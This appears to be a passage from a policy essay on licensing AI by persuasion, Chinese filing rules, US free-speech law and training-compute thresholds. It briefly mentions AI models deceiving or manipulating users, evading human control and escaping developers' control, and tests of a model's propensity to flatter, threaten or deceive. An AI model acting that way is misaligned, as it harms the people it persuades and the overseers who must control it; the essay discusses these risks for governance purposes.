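The other choice is to test the model as the developer ships it. The result may be a poor guide to how the model influences beliefs after a political consultancy writes its own prompt and adds its own reward model. Requiring a new license for every such change would be unworkable for general-purpose software.

An influence test therefore makes more sense for a product than for a model. A company that runs a campaign chatbot knows the chatbot's instructions and roughly who will talk to it, and an examiner can test that combination. But the law must first identify campaign chatbots by their use, and the persuasion score only decides which of them need a license. Like IBM's precision regulation, this approach would also do little about anonymous propagandists.

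### OpenAI's persuasion category

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a category of danger for about 16 months. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, listed persuasion beside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Each category had four levels, from low to critical, and a scorecard for the current assessment. These levels were a voluntary version of the graded criterion that a license based on influence would need.

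The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped persuasion as a category. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself, and it doesn't include persuasion in its list of areas that need more research either. To qualify for tracking, a capability must offer a plausible route to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Tests of the capability must correspond closely to that harm. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with earlier tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

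OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not meet these criteria and that many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its work on standards for tracing where content comes from, and to state bills on the subject. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this reasoning "entirely unpersuasive to me". He argued that OpenAI was treating persuasion as an ordinary and reversible problem, and that persuasion might not stay that way as models improve.

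OpenAI's argument is strongest on measurement. A persuasion effect is easy to measure, but a score on attitudes to tax policy doesn't closely track deaths or economic damage. The 2026 follow-up also partly supports the view that the effects are reversible, since most of the change in opinion faded. But the consequences may be irreversible, because an election result stands after voters' opinions drift back, and a fraud victim may never recover the money.

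Other reactions appeared in Fortune (2025). Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see the framework updated but criticized OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a narrower purpose. Further training can change how persuasive a model is, so his criticism is relevant here even though it wasn't specifically about persuasion.

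### Manipulation in Google DeepMind's framework and the EU code

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The April 2026 version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), sets one critical level for this risk. A model reaches that level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

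Google tests a new frontier model against its critical levels before first releasing it outside the company. If a model reaches the manipulation level, Google may release it only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk, based on a written safety case. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that the framework has limited external accountability and doesn't name who can block a release.

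Google marks the level as exploratory and doesn't specify how large a change is substantial or which contexts are high-stakes. A statute would have to define both. The definition also covers only misuse, so it would not cover the accidental slant that Gary Marcus described to the Senate in 2023. Google expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly than some other harms and society to be able to defend itself, so it sees no need for security measures that would greatly slow innovation.

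OpenAI's documents cover manipulation again because of European rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists them as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If a developer finds a risk unacceptable, it must reduce it and assess the model again. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, explains that signing the code is voluntary. The code sets no persuasion score above which a developer needs permission.

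In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with the EU code and a California law. The framework counts harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and defines it as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", with election interference as one example. It sets out three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, so the graded levels of 2023 have not returned. OpenAI explains that it is still working out how to assess this risk, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

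### Telling manipulation from persuasion

The companies and the EU target manipulation because they don't want to stop people from changing their minds for good reasons. A persuasion experiment can't distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion, because made-up claims can change people's beliefs as much as sound evidence does.

Counting false claims is the most practical way to add the missing information. Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search check 466,769 claims from the conversations in their study. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, so a regulator could run such a check before release. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the share was lower in some of the most persuasive set-ups. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under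 other prompts.

Falsehood didn't seem to make the models persuasive, though. A large Llama model told to invent information made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues again found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. A regulator could therefore require accuracy without making chatbots much less persuasive. Accuracy is also an incomplete test of honesty, since a model can mislead people by stating only the true facts that favor one side.

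Asking users whether they felt deceived doesn't help much in detecting false claims. In the 2026 study, whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false. Telling people that they are talking to an AI may not protect them, since earlier research found that labeling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

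Manipulation can also mean getting around a person's judgment, and the evidence on this can be read two ways. A model that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes may be giving someone an unusually full set of reasons, or more claims than they can check or answer. AI lost its advantage when it was limited to human speed, which fits both readings. Its effects faded no faster than those of human persuaders, which is some evidence, though not conclusive, that people hadn't simply been overwhelmed.

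Google DeepMind (2026) tried to measure manipulation more directly in experiments it described that March. Researchers recorded participants' attitudes, randomly assigned the participants to an AI conversation or a comparison without AI, and then measured their attitudes and behavior. Only some of the AI models had explicit instructions to steer people. The researchers distinguished how well manipulation works (efficacy) from how readily a model uses it (propensity).

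A regulator could test propensity before release by checking whether a model flatters, threatens or deceives people when its task is only to win an argument. Somebody would have to list the forbidden tactics, and people would dispute some cases, such as whether frightening a smoker with accurate cancer statistics is manipulation or good medical advice. The test would also be less informative about deliberate misuse, because a propagandist can supply the tactics in the prompt.

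A law could require developers to report persuasion scores, false-claim rates and manipulative habits before release, even if these measurements are much less precise than licensing requires. To refuse a license, a regulator has to decide that a particular score is too high. If it judged by persuasion alone, it could end up banning a model for making accurate arguments too well, which in the United States would invite a free-speech challenge.

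## China's approval rule for services that can shape public opinion

Since August 2023, China has required companies to get official clearance for AI services that can shape public opinion, but it does not measure how persuasive those services are. Article 17 of the country's Interim Measures for generative AI covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", in the unofficial translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator.

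This rule is the closest of any in force to the influence criterion Altman suggested. But Altman spoke of a model's ability to influence a person's beliefs, while the Chinese phrase describes a kind of service.

### Where the phrase comes from

The CAC wrote the phrase for social media, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The official definition, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), lists services including forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streaming, "information sharing" and mini-apps, then adds any other service that gives people a channel for expressing opinions or could "incite the public to engage in specific activities". It sets no minimum audience or strength of effect. China Media Project took it to include any service that could affect the news cycle, set the public agenda or support collective action.

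The 2018 rules required providers to assess their own security, or hire someone to do it. Much of the assessment covered how they verified users' real identities, kept records of what users posted and helped the police and state security agencies with investigations. They had to send a report of the assessment to the local internet regulator and police before launching a new service. If a service's user base grew markedly and this changed its power to shape public opinion, they had 30 working days to send another.

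The 2022 algorithm rules added a filing requirement. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), providers whose services can shape public opinion must submit details such as the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment. The rules also require regulators to grade providers by factors including their influence on public opinion, their number of users and how far they interfere with users' behavior.

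AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* shows that the first draft of the generative AI rules, from April 2023, would have required a security assessment before any generative AI product served the public. The final version requires one only from services that fit the 2018 definition (Library of Congress, 2023). That narrowed the rule on paper, but a public chatbot easily fits the definition, which includes chat rooms and information sharing.

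### The procedure and the content tests

Article 17 names only the security assessment and the algorithm filing, but companies now also face a filing for the generative AI service itself. According to a 2026 legal guide, Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?"), a company that trains its own model and offers it to the public must file the service and describe where the model and training data came from, what the service can do, and how the company controls content and risk. A company that only connects its product to a model someone else has filed goes through a lighter registration with the local regulator.

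A government standards committee set out the content tests in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the document as the standard for the Article 17 assessment. A national standard followed and took effect in November 2025. According to the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the national standard is meant mainly for services that can shape public opinion and supports their filing. Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the organizations that helped draft it.

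The table gives the main pass marks. The 5% and 90% limits are in the standard's text, and the other figures come from a commercial guide by Tech Jacks Solutions.

| What the provider checks | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Each source of training data, sampled before and after collection | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| A 10% sample of the training data, scanned by software | At least 98% acceptable |
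| Answers to 1,000 test questions | At least 90% free of all 31 listed risks |
| 300 questions that the model should refuse | At least 95% refused |

Staff must also check 4,000 items of training data by hand. A model can give unacceptable answers to 100 of the 1,000 questions and still pass. The standard also requires it to answer any question that isn't obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to draw out illegal content, so it can't pass by refusing everything.

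Much of what counts as unacceptable is political. The Interim Measures require providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and they prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. They also prohibit content that most countries would want to limit, such as incitement to terrorism and ethnic hatred. Under the standard, providers should make answers agree more closely with common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception".

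None of these tests measures how persuasive a service is. A chatbot could pass even if it argued for government policy more persuasively than any human debater, and an unpersuasive one would fail if it often mentioned forbidden subjects. The state chooses which services to review based on their influence, but it reviews them for whether their content is acceptable.

### Registration on paper, a license in practice

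Chinese law distinguishes a filing from a permit. Article 23 of the Interim Measures separately requires providers to obtain any permits needed under other laws. The 2022 rules also resemble a registration scheme. A provider must file within ten working days after starting a service, and the authorities have 30 working days to respond. They can refuse a filing only if the documents are incomplete.

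In practice, the authorities require companies to file a generative AI service before it can enter the market. The cyber bureau of the Ministry of Public Security calls filing an "admission procedure" and says it doesn't prove that a service is safe, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*. The lawyers' guide on Mondaq also lists filing and registration among the duties a company must complete before launch. It describes a company that assumed it had nothing more to do because its product used a filed model, until the local regulator ordered it to comply.

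Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign with unfiled and unregistered services among its first targets. The first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, though for many kinds of violations. Officials also work through the platforms that distribute AI products. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of Chinese AI governance in 2025, describes how Shanghai's regulator had 15 large platforms remove unfiled AI products and posts advertising them.

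A government that can withhold a filing and remove products that lack one in effect has a licensing system. The 2022 rules also let it cancel a filing obtained with false documents. It has less control over later versions, because the same rules let providers report changes to the filed information within ten working days after making them. CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and revise their models quickly.

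### What the rule covers in practice

AI services on mobile phones show most clearly how broad the criterion is. In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven AI services that run on phones, including those of Apple, Huawei and Samsung, had completed the filing. According to Yesky's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案*, Samsung's service can summarize messages, help edit photos and remove noise from recordings. Few people would consider noise removal a threat to public opinion, but the same service also generates text. The first question in the Mondaq guide is whether a company offers generative AI to the public in China, and a company that does should expect to file or register, whatever its product is for.

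The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory can train a highly persuasive model without filing it, and so can a company that runs a question-answering tool for its own employees. The exemption fits the rule's purpose, since a model that the public can't use is unlikely to sway public opinion. It would be a serious gap in a law meant to cover models that could be stolen or escape their developers' control.

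According to the guide, a company that runs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers and offers it to the public usually has to file. Writing prompts for a filed model or connecting it to a company's documents normally doesn't require a new filing, but substantial further training may. The guide says regulators haven't published a precise line between changes that require a new filing and changes that don't. Regulators using a persuasion test would also have to decide which changes to a model require a new test.

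The number of filings has grown quickly. The earlier counts in the table come from Cui (2025), writing in China Daily, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The April 2026 count comes from the Mondaq guide, and the latest counts come from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
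|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

So the rule hasn't stopped Chinese companies from releasing AI services in large numbers. The counts include only successful filings, though, and don't show how many applicants gave up, withdrew or changed their product to pass.

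For local companies the delay seems moderate. Beijing's government said in February 2026 that it had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). But Beijing was promoting its own service, and a two-month average can include some very long cases. Even two months is a long time in an industry where a leading model may lose its lead within weeks.

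Apple waited much longer. It launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the United States in October 2024 but completed the Chinese filing only on July 8, 2026. ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) gives the filing number, which contains the digits 20250616. If Apple applied on that date, June 16, 2025, the filing alone took almost 13 months. Apple also had to arrange for Alibaba's Qwen models to supply some of the features, so the filing may not explain the whole delay. Foreign companies can't avoid the rule by serving China from abroad, because the Interim Measures let the CAC have non-compliant foreign services blocked.

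The emphasis on content may also have drawn attention away from other dangers. Lianhe Zaobao reports that police inspected AI services that had already filed or registered and found problems with training data at more than 60% of the companies. The police bureau said that most operators still focused on making models produce fewer wrong statements. Many couldn't verify how their systems handled data, and attackers could bypass some models' protections to obtain personal information or passwords.

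### Human-like services and the user threshold

On July 15, 2026, China added rules for AI companions and similar services. According to Just Security, a US law and policy journal, the rules cover services that imitate a person's personality and communication style and sustain an emotional interaction with the user. Ordinary customer service and question-and-answer tools are exempt.

Providers must send a safety assessment to the provincial regulator before launch. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, they must do so again when a service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The 2018 rules had instead required a new assessment when the user base was "markedly increasing", which left providers to guess what that meant. Both thresholds are far lower than the 100 million users in Gary Marcus's proposal, although he wanted to require a license, not just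 a new assessment.

These rules cover services that interact emotionally with users, but the strength of a service's effect on users doesn't trigger the assessment. A companion with 150,000 users who each chat for five minutes a month crosses the monthly threshold, while one with 50,000 users who talk to it for four hours a day doesn't, even though it probably influences its users' lives much more. The draft rules addressed heavy use separately by requiring providers to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and to let users leave easily, according to a summary by Mayer Brown (2026).

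Separate ethics measures that China issued in March 2026 come closer to using influence itself as a trigger. They require expert review of some high-risk AI activities that affect people's behavior, emotions or health, according to Latham & Watkins. The 2025 draft listed research on systems for guiding public opinion among such activities. The review can apply to work that the Interim Measures exempt because it never reaches the public.

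### The free-speech objection in the United States

An American version of Article 17 would almost certainly face a challenge under the First Amendment, which bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". If Congress required a license for any chatbot with a persuasion effect of ten points or more, and an agency refused one to a chatbot that scored 13, the developer could argue that the government had suppressed speech because it was persuasive.

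It could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using pharmacy records to aim their sales pitches at doctors. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that a state may not suppress speech or burden its speakers because it finds the speech too persuasive. That reasoning comes close to ruling out a license based on a persuasion score alone.

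The license would also be a prior restraint, meaning that officials could stop speech before anyone heard it. US courts are more suspicious of this than of punishment afterward, because a censor can suppress something without ever having to show that it did harm. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed states to require approval of films before they were shown, but only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to enforce a ban and carried the burden of proof there. An AI agency that could take months over an application and leave the developer to sue would fail that test.

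An even closer case is *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down North Carolina's requirement that professional fundraisers get a license before asking people for donations. It did so partly because the law set no limit on how long officials could take to decide on a license. Hackenburg and colleagues used professional fundraisers as one of their human benchmarks, and a state that can't easily license these fundraisers needs a good reason to license the AI they were compared with.

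One possible reason is that a chatbot isn't a speaker. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that a model's answers don't express any person's ideas, because the developer doesn't choose the answers and usually doesn't know what they will be. On this view, the government could regulate AI output much as it regulates other dangerous products.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue the opposite in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023): that the First Amendment generally protects the output, largely because users have a right to receive information. The Supreme Court recognized such a right in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the recipients, not those of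 the foreign governments that sent the mail. A chatbot's users could make the same argument even if the chatbot has no rights.

The question came before a federal court in Florida when a mother sued Character Technologies, the maker of a companion chatbot. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with the chatbot. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' First Amendment rights. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't rule out either scholarly position.

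Even if judges accepted the license, a regulator would have to decide which influence is acceptable. Refusing every persuasive chatbot would keep useful ones off the market. Approving only some would require the regulator to judge their purposes or opinions, and China shows the danger of that. Justice Robert Jackson warned against giving the state this role when the Supreme Court considered a Texas law that made union organizers register before recruiting members. He wrote in *Thomas v. Collins* (1945) that the American founders didn't trust any government to separate truth from falsehood for the people.

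### Rules that might survive

Supporters of regulation can answer much of this by giving up on licensing influence as such. They could target deception instead. After *Riley*, states still wanted to stop dishonest fundraisers, and in 2003 the Supreme Court allowed Illinois to sue some that had allegedly lied about how much of each donation went to charity. The state had to prove fraud after the fact, which left honest fundraisers free to speak without permission. The same approach would work against a company whose chatbot makes false claims to sell something. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, published a draft policy statement on manipulating the output of AI systems, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly review by the law firm Merits & Tree.

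A rule against deception is legally weaker when it covers political speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, and most of the justices feared giving the government a general power to punish lies. A law against false statements by political chatbots would face the same objection unless it covered only narrow falsehoods, such as the wrong date for an election.

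Governments can also regulate how a product behaves, whatever opinions it expresses. Judge Conway allowed claims against Character Technologies to proceed insofar as they concerned defects in the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. China's draft requirements for breaks and an easy exit are rules of this kind, and a US legislature could adopt them without copying China's content tests. The Just Security article argues for more proactive and comprehensive regulation of the risks from AI companions, ideally at the federal level. A law could require safety features for children or ban chatbots that pretend to be human, and companies could comply without getting approval before launch.

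The government's reason for a rule can also determine whether courts uphold it. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban in the United States. The government had argued that China could collect Americans' data and secretly manipulate what they saw. The Court based its decision on the data-collection argument. A license that tested whether a model could help with biological weapons would likewise have a reason unrelated to the model's opinions, although publishing a model's weights might still raise a free-speech claim. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel held that requiring a government license to publish encryption code was a prior restraint. The full court later withdrew that opinion, so it isn't a binding precedent.

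Of these replies, only Salib's argument would save a license based on persuasion itself, and only if courts agree that users' right to listen doesn't protect AI output. The other replies lead to narrower rules, most of which don't need a license.

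## Licensing by training compute

A license based on training compute largely avoids the free-speech problem of an influence criterion, because a regulator can count arithmetic operations without judging what a model says. Developers also plan large training runs in detail, so they know before they start roughly how much compute a model will need. But two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in what they can do.

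### The 2023 proposal for frontier models

Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI by dangerous capabilities, not by compute. Their examples were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, spreading highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, launching catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Altman had also mentioned persuasion two months earlier, in an improvised answer to Senator Ossoff. The definition included models that could have such capabilities, because many of the proposed rules would apply before anyone had tested the model.

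One paper described two stages of licensing. A deployment license would allow a developer to release a model widely, as long as it met a set of safety standards. A development license would come before training. To get one, a developer might have to show that it could protect the model from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new run. Licensing at this stage is less common but has precedents. In the US, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before test flights, and laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must generally register with the government and accept inspections.

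Anderljung and colleagues did not think any model in use in mid-2023 was risky enough to need a license, and they warned that licensing such models could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also wanted governments to invest first in safety standards, testing methods and expert staff.

"Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledges that its definition of frontier AI is too imprecise for a law. An appendix considers covering any foundation model trained with more than a threshold amount of compute, such as 10²⁶ operations. Developers would know in advance whether they needed a license, and anyone who could afford such a training run, at roughly $100 million, could probably afford to comply. The paper also suggests exempting models below the threshold, so that small companies and universities could be certain the law didn't apply to them.

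Another option was to cover any model expected to be more capable than the best model already shown to be safe. Altman had suggested something similar in his written answers to the Senate a few weeks earlier. But a new model that uses less compute than a safe one may still be more dangerous if it has better data or a better algorithm. The regulator would have to decide which differences matter. Anderljung and colleagues found no option fully satisfying and recommended none.

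*Certified Safe* sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and describes a full licensing procedure run by an imaginary Federal AI Administration. A developer first reports how much compute it plans to use. If the amount is below the threshold, the developer can normally go ahead, although the agency could require a review if the model falls just short or has an untried design. Above the threshold, a board of officials and independent experts reviews the design, training data and planned safeguards.

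The developer must also predict what the model will be able to do at several points during training. The agency uses these predictions to set the safeguards, which gives the developer a reason to be accurate. If it overestimates the model's abilities, it pays for safeguards it doesn't need, and if it underestimates them, the agency may pause the run.

### Calculating training compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each training token, the computer performs about six operations for every parameter, which is one of the numbers in the model's weights. Two of the six, a multiplication and an addition, help produce the model's prediction. The other four help work out how to adjust the parameter. This gives a simple estimate:

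training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the threshold of 10²⁶ that the United States used. With the same number of parameters, the model would fall below the EU threshold with fewer than about 4.2 trillion training tokens and would reach the US threshold at about 42 trillion.

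An outsider can check the estimate against the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed, training the model above would take 40,000 of them about 12 weeks. A cloud company doesn't need to see the model or its data to know that a customer rented this many chips.

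The formula is harder to apply to models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. The lower figure is correct because idle parameters do no arithmetic, but a carelessly written law could require the higher one. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that existing rules create loopholes by leaving out such details.

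### What the European and American lines trigger

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. It doesn't need a license or other approval before releasing the model. The Commission can still block the model later by asking the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses.

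The Commission can also decide that a model below the line poses systemic risk. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article by a US law firm, points out that the Act allows other evidence of high capability, including benchmarks, so a developer can't be sure of escaping by staying under 10²⁵. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider:

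- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text and images
- test results, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- the number of registered users, and the model's reach among businesses

The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. This criterion measures reach, but it is only one factor in the Commission's decision. Counting businesses makes sense for a general-purpose model, because each business may build a product that inherits the model's faults. But a corner shop counts the same as a bank with 20 million customers.

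President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the American threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. A company training a model above that threshold had to tell the government about its plans, describe how it protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

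Days before the revocation, the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that also used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It would have required a license to send the weights of some models abroad, but not to develop or release them in the United States. The Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025. The threshold remains in a California law and in several bills before Congress.

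The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how courts and regulators might use training compute as a proxy for a system's risk, even under existing laws that don't specify a compute figure.

### How many models would need a license

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They projected that the compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year and estimated how much of it would go into training released models. They divided that amount among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

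The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in parentheses. The first two columns of counts are running totals, and the last column includes only models released that year.

| Year | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
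| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

When *Certified Safe* appeared in 2024, no model had crossed its compute threshold, and its author expected the regulator to see few applications. The median forecast implies about 34 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028. If each review took ten months, the FDA's target for a standard drug application, the regulator would be reviewing about 28 models at once. It might cope, but it would need many more AI specialists than it would for a handful of reviews.

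The wide ranges are justified. Kumar and Manning checked that their ranges included the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but this was an easy test because they had used data from those years to build their method. Their database includes only notable models, which probably makes the medians too low. But the count also includes models that no American or European law would cover, such as those offered only in China.

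The last column shows what would happen if the threshold rose with the largest training run. Suppose a law covers every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. If that run used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵. The number of new models above the threshold stays at about 15 a year as the threshold rises, which makes it much easier to plan an agency's staffing.

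But if one company then trains a model with 5 × 10²⁷ operations, the threshold rises tenfold, and a new model with 10²⁶ operations no longer needs a license, even though it is no safer than before. Kumar and Manning say the choice depends partly on whether danger comes from a model's absolute compute or from its lead over other models. A lead may matter most in cybersecurity, where defenders can use newer models to fix vulnerabilities that older ones could exploit. It seems less relevant to biological weapons, because a better model doesn't make an existing pathogen harmless.

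Altman told Senator Ossoff that better algorithms might require a lower compute threshold. If algorithms become twice as efficient every year, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations must fall to 2.5 × 10²⁵ after two years to keep covering the same capability. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by a formula tied to new models' test results, much as governments adjust some payments for inflation.

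A falling threshold soon covers smaller developers, though. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a run of 10²⁶ operations at about $70 million, under optimistic assumptions about chip prices. They cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that rate, a run at the lowered threshold would cost about $9 million two years later. Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise the threshold, for example if experience shows that models above it pose little risk.

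### How well compute tracks danger

Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab when she wrote her essay, had co-authored the white paper with Anderljung, though its contributors didn't have to agree with every claim. A year later, she argued that compute thresholds as governments had written them would probably fail. Neither the EU nor the US had explained why it chose its number. Larger models do produce more toxic text and leak more private data, but models far below either threshold already have these problems. She also argued that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is set correctly.

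Hooker's most striking evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. But the EU and US thresholds are based on training compute, not size. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion. The formula gives about 7 × 10²³ operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Llama, released seven months later, therefore did better with about a fifth of the compute. This is still a serious problem for a fixed threshold, but a smaller one than the difference in size suggests.

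Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to make it more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, but none of these links is perfect. They argue that Hooker misjudged the purpose of compute thresholds. As in Koessler's paper with Schuett and Anderljung, compute would serve only as a first filter, deciding which developers must notify the government and test their models. Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test, but using less compute without a better training method makes the whole model worse.

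Using compute as a first filter to decide which models are tested deals well with false alarms, since a harmless model above the threshold can pass its tests and go on sale, but it deals less well with misses, because a dangerous model below the threshold is never tested. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 with further training in reasoning. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, yet training V3 had used only a third of the compute that the EU sets as its threshold. A first filter should pick out a model that performs nearly as well as the leading ones, even though these results don't prove R1 was dangerous.

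The case for using compute as a first filter is also weaker when crossing the threshold triggers a license requirement. Heim and Koessler say that crude measures should trigger light requirements and that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. Notifying a regulator takes little effort, whereas waiting for permission to train can delay a developer by months. A development license also has to rely more on compute, because the model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested, and a false alarm at that stage can cause this delay needlessly. A compute threshold therefore suits a notification rule or a deployment license better than a development license.

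Hooker prefers an index that combines several measures, and a threshold that adjusts to cover a fixed percentile of the models released each year. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers based on her essay, also recommends thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting operations. Cohere sells AI models, so it has an interest in how the law defines them.

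A percentile also has drawbacks. If developers release 200 models in a year, the top 5% contains ten, but releasing another 200 trivial variants of small models would raise that to 20 without any change at the frontier. A developer also couldn't be sure before training whether its model would be in the top 5%, which removes one of the main advantages of using compute.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes prepared at the governor's request, accepts that thresholds are "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that policymakers first decide what a threshold is supposed to achieve. They should then be able to replace the metric as well as change the cutoff.

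### Compute spent after pretraining

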